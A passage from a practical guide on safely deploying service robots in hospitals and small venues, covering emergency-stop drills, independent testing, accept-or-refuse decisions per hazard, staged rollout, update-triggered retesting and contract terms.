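The robot appears to be an X2 from the Chinese company AgiBot, according to The American Bazaar. If so, the staff's difficulty is easy to understand. According to AgiBot's X2 manual, the user triggers the emergency stop by pressing L1, R1 and Create at the same time on a PlayStation 5 controller. Pressing the triangle button instead of R1 makes the robot wave. The controller also takes priority over the phone app, so an employee with the app may have had the weaker of the two controls.

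Pressing the right buttons would have created another danger, because the X2's joints go limp and the robot, which weighs about 35 kg, collapses. AgiBot recommends keeping people at least 1 m away, but the robot is 1.31 m tall and could topple onto someone standing farther away than that. The company also tells users to put a protective frame around the robot and forbids handling it while it is moving. In the restaurant, it would have fallen among three people holding it, beside a table where diners may have had boiling broth. Restarting it could also cause confusion, because one passage of the manual states that pressing L2 and X after an emergency stop prepares the robot to sit, and another states that the same buttons prepare it to stand.

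A button on the robot is easier to find, though not always easier to reach. Rainbow Robotics' legged robot, the RBQ, has a stop button on its rear, so someone standing in front of a moving RBQ would have to get behind it to press the button. In its *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the company tells users to allow up to about 1 m for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

For its own drill, the hospital picks ten employees who have never touched the robot, including a night nurse, a cleaner and a receptionist. One at a time, with no instructions, they have to stop it as it drives towards a dummy. The hospital might require all ten to succeed within five seconds. If three of them look for a switch on the wrong side, the hospital should ask the developer for a second button before considering more training, since visitors won't be trained. Staff should repeat the drill every few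 months, because people forget and new colleagues arrive.

### What to leave to an independent tester

The hospital should hire an outside tester for work that needs special equipment or could injure someone, such as contact-force measurements, laser spoofing, and attacks by someone who knows the robot's defences.

The tester should also repeat some of the developer's own tests, which the hospital picks at random. If one in ten of the developer's results is wrong, and repeating a test would always expose the error, then repeating 20 tests gives an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong result. If a repeated test clearly contradicts the developer's result, the hospital has reason to doubt the rest of the file.

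Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, is a good start, but it covers only the methods listed in the laboratory's scope of accreditation. A laboratory accredited for electrical safety may have no experience attacking a VLA. Few laboratories, if any, will have an accredited method for that, so the hospital should ask who will do the work and which systems they have successfully attacked before. It can also ask for an anonymised report on a robot that failed.

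Testing companies depend on developers for repeat business, while a hospital may hire them only once. The hospital should therefore choose and pay the tester, agree on a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result, and receive the report at the same time as the developer. The developer can add comments but should not be able to edit the findings.

### Accept, accept with limits, or refuse

The hospital then goes through its hazard table row by row.

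- *Accept* if the evidence applies to the deployed configuration, covers the conditions on site and meets the pass criterion.
- *Accept with limits* if the evidence is missing or a test failed, but a limit removes the hazard or keeps the robot within conditions where the evidence is good enough. Something more dependable than people's memory has to enforce the limit.
- *Refuse* if neither applies, and write down what would reopen the decision.

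The whole robot gets the outcome of its worst row. Excellent results on dropped boxes don't make up for a failure to stop. Švarný and colleagues use a similar rule, in which a high risk means redesigning the application, and a moderate risk means reducing it or admitting only trained specialists. A hospital can't restrict a public corridor to specialists, so it has to limit the robot instead.

Suppose the developer has traced the late braking to a safety controller that kept restarting, fixed the fault, and then recorded 450 stops, none of them late. Without that fix and those results, the hospital would have to refuse the robot, even at a lower speed or for shorter hours. The arm stays locked until the new lids pass their test. The robot carries only linen because the conditions of use still don't mention medicines. Two problems remain.

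The first is a failed test. With 30 kg on board and damp vinyl under its wheels, the robot took up to 1.25 seconds and 0.62 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. The separation formula then gives

S = 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.25) + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.62 + 0.3 = 3.44 m

but the stop zone reaches only 3 m. At 0.5 m/s, the same brakes should stop the robot in about 0.63 seconds and 0.16 m, which reduces S to 1.9 m. The hospital confirms this by repeating the test at the lower speed.

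The second is a missing item, because the developer has never tested whether the robot detects children. It promises a report in eight weeks on 300 runs. The hospital's own ten runs with a child-sized dummy went well, but they do not rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. Until the report arrives, the hospital could run the robot only from 7 to 11 a.m., before the dialysis patients cross at noon and visitors bring children in the afternoon.

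| | All day | 7 to 11 a.m. only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Refuse: it stops too late, and nobody has shown that it detects children | Refuse: it stops too late, and a floor can be wet at any hour |
| 0.5 m/s | Refuse: nobody has shown that it detects children | Accept with limits |

Neither the speed limit nor the restriction on hours is enough alone. Even with both, a child might turn up at nine in the morning. The hospital accepts that risk because this should rarely happen and the few runs with the dummy went without problems. It records this reasoning and the name of whoever approved it. The safety controller enforces the speed limit, and a timer keeps the robot in its dock outside the permitted hours.

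These limits reduce the distance the robot can cover from 43 km (12 hours at 1.0 m/s) to 7 km (4 hours at 0.5 m/s), about a sixth as much. The hospital may decide that a robot this restricted isn't worth the rent, which is a sensible reason to wait.

A good report on children would not be enough to allow the robot to run at 0.5 m/s in the afternoons, because a child running at 3 m/s needs a separation distance of 3.03 m on the damp floor, just beyond the stop zone. If the robot runs at 0.4 m/s, the required distance falls to 2.6 m.

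Each limit also needs its own check. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* recommends repeating the risk assessment after every corrective measure, because the measure can create or worsen other dangers. Halving the robot's speed, for example, doubles the time it spends crossing in front of each fire door.

### Opening in stages

Even after accepting the robot, the hospital should introduce it gradually, because the hospital's table may have missed something. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a much more demanding setting. The robots would first prove basic skills such as grasping in a laboratory, then show in simulations and varied places that the skills carry over, and then work in a realistic operating room without a patient. After that, they would clean and prepare rooms, and later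 work closer to the sterile field as nursing assistants. They would advance only after meeting safety thresholds set beforehand.

The proposal is a perspective article, and it notes a lack of meaningful studies showing that humanoids are safe in surgery. It treats homes and elderly care as lower-stakes places to gather experience, which is questionable because a frail person alone with a robot has nobody nearby to press the stop button. A better idea, which the hospital can copy, is to score whether the robot understood an instruction separately from how well it carried it out. A flawless delivery to the wrong ward would then pass on execution but fail on understanding.

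For the hospital robot, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Empty site: a closed corridor with dummies | Software and safety settings match the test reports; every stop control works | The robot touches a dummy or needs more distance than its stop zone allows |
| Trained staff only: the basement linen corridor | Every row of the table has adequate evidence or an enforced limit; ten people have passed the stop drill | The robot touches anyone, a safety function fails, or staff bypass a limit |
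| Supervised public hours: the main corridor in the morning, with a porter beside the robot | Two weeks in the basement with no reason to stop | Any of the above, or the porter has to prevent a collision |
| Normal use within the limits | 3,000 encounters with people and no reason to stop; someone has reviewed every intervention | Any of the above, or a change to the robot, the route or the people on it |

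After a stop, the robot goes back at least one stage and returns only when somebody has found the cause. At 40 people an hour and four hours a day, 3,000 encounters take about four working weeks. Even with no failures in those encounters, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% per encounter, or about one failure every six days.

A robot noodle shop in Beijing opened in fewer steps. *Robot-run noodle shop begins trial in Beijing* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the shop served more than 130 employees of the company that built it, and that it planned to admit the public by the end of the month. Starting with employees is sensible, but they probably know to keep out of a robot's way, and they are unlikely to include young children. A few supervised days with ordinary customers would test the robots more thoroughly.

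### Which changes void which evidence

*Physical AI* argues that safeguards after delivery should maintain and revise the evidence gathered before delivery, rather than start an unrelated monitoring process. To do this, the hospital needs to know which results each change affects.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Every test that involves the VLA, including handovers and attacks | Braking and scanner tests, if the checksum of the safety settings is unchanged |
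| New camera or scanner | Detection and spoofing tests; for a camera, VLA tests too | Braking tests, if the reaction time is unchanged |
| New gripper | Contact force and pressure at the arm, holding a load, handovers | Stopping tests of the base, if the weight is unchanged |
| New floor plan | Tests of routes, exits, positioning and speed limits at doorways | Contact tests, unless people can now be trapped against something |
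| New group of users | The pass criteria, and every decision based on them | The measurements themselves |

The last row is easy to miss because the robot itself hasn't changed. If the hospital opens a children's clinic beside the corridor, the robot still stops in the same distance, but the morning hours no longer keep it away from children.

Documents also change, so the hospital should note the version of every manual it relies on and check for a newer one before each drill. For example, AgiBot added emergency stop instructions to the manual for the G2, its wheeled humanoid, on 14 February 2026, in version 0.21, according to the manual's version history (AgiBot, 2026). An operator that had printed version 0.20 two days earlier would have trained its staff without those instructions.

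AgiBot advises X2 owners to update regularly to prevent vulnerabilities. Delaying an update leaves the robot open to attack, but installing one that affects movement can void months of tests. One compromise is to install an urgent fix at once and send the robot back to the basement until the retests are finished.

### What the contract should say

Several contract terms follow from this:

- Notice before updates. The developer installs nothing without the hospital's written consent. It gives 30 days' notice, or 24 hours for an urgent security fix, with a list of the changes and the tests it has repeated.
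- Rollback. The developer can restore the previous version within a day. If that version has a security flaw, the temporary limits that went with it come back as well.
- Retests. The party that makes a change pays for the tests it voids. The developer pays after retraining the VLA, and the hospital pays after moving a wall.
- Logs. The hospital can read the robot's operational log, including the software versions, without asking the developer.
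- Incidents. Each side tells the other within 24 hours about any contact, near miss or failed safety function. The developer also reports incidents at other customers' sites.
- Suspension. The hospital can stop using the robot immediately and without penalty, and pays no rent while the developer investigates a safety problem. The most senior nurse on duty can make this decision at 3 a.m.

The suspension clause makes the other clauses easier to enforce, because a developer that loses rent every day of a suspension has a reason to investigate quickly. It also means a nurse with doubts about the robot doesn't have to weigh them against the hospital's budget.

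### What a small operator can do

A café or a local museum has no engineers and can't commission a laser test, but it can still do much of the on-site work in a day with a shop dummy, a borrowed wheelchair, cardboard boxes and a phone. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) provides a free list that users can cut down to what they need and download as a Word file. Its 48 topics cover the robot, the people and the site before, during and after a deployment. The team wrote it for researchers and refined it after interviews with six experts, so it records experience and has not been tested as a safety method. A café owner could still use it as a reminder to check on site whether the robot's wheels suit the ground, since small wheels that run well on marble may get stuck on cobbles.

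A small operator that can't get evidence should choose a robot and a setting that need less of it. A light, slow robot without an arm has fewer hazards to test. For a performing humanoid, a solid barrier placed farther away than the robot can reach or fall is more useful than a certificate the owner can't interpret. If the robot comes with a hired handler, the owner should ask the handler to demonstrate the emergency stop before the doors open, and send them home if they can't. Museums that rent the same model could split the cost of one independent report, as long as their robots run the same software.

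### Whether such demands keep useful robots out

Developers could reasonably object that requiring this evidence would keep useful robots out of hospitals. Porters injure their backs moving linen, and those injuries continue while robots are being tested. Large developers can afford long test programmes more easily than small ones, so strict buyers might have fewer robots to choose from. A hospital that waits for complete evidence will never buy a robot, because no robot will ever have it.

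But the decision rule doesn't require complete evidence. It lets the hospital robot start work on weekday mornings, eight weeks before the report on children arrives. Testing also takes much less time per customer when customers share the results. At five minutes a run, 300 runs with a child-sized dummy take 25 hours, or 15 minutes per customer if the developer has 100 customers who need the result.

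The objection is strongest where a demand has little to do with the hazard. A café with a knee-high robot that carries napkins at walking pace has no reason to pay for a test attack with a tracking laser, and should spend the money on a second stop button and an afternoon of drills.
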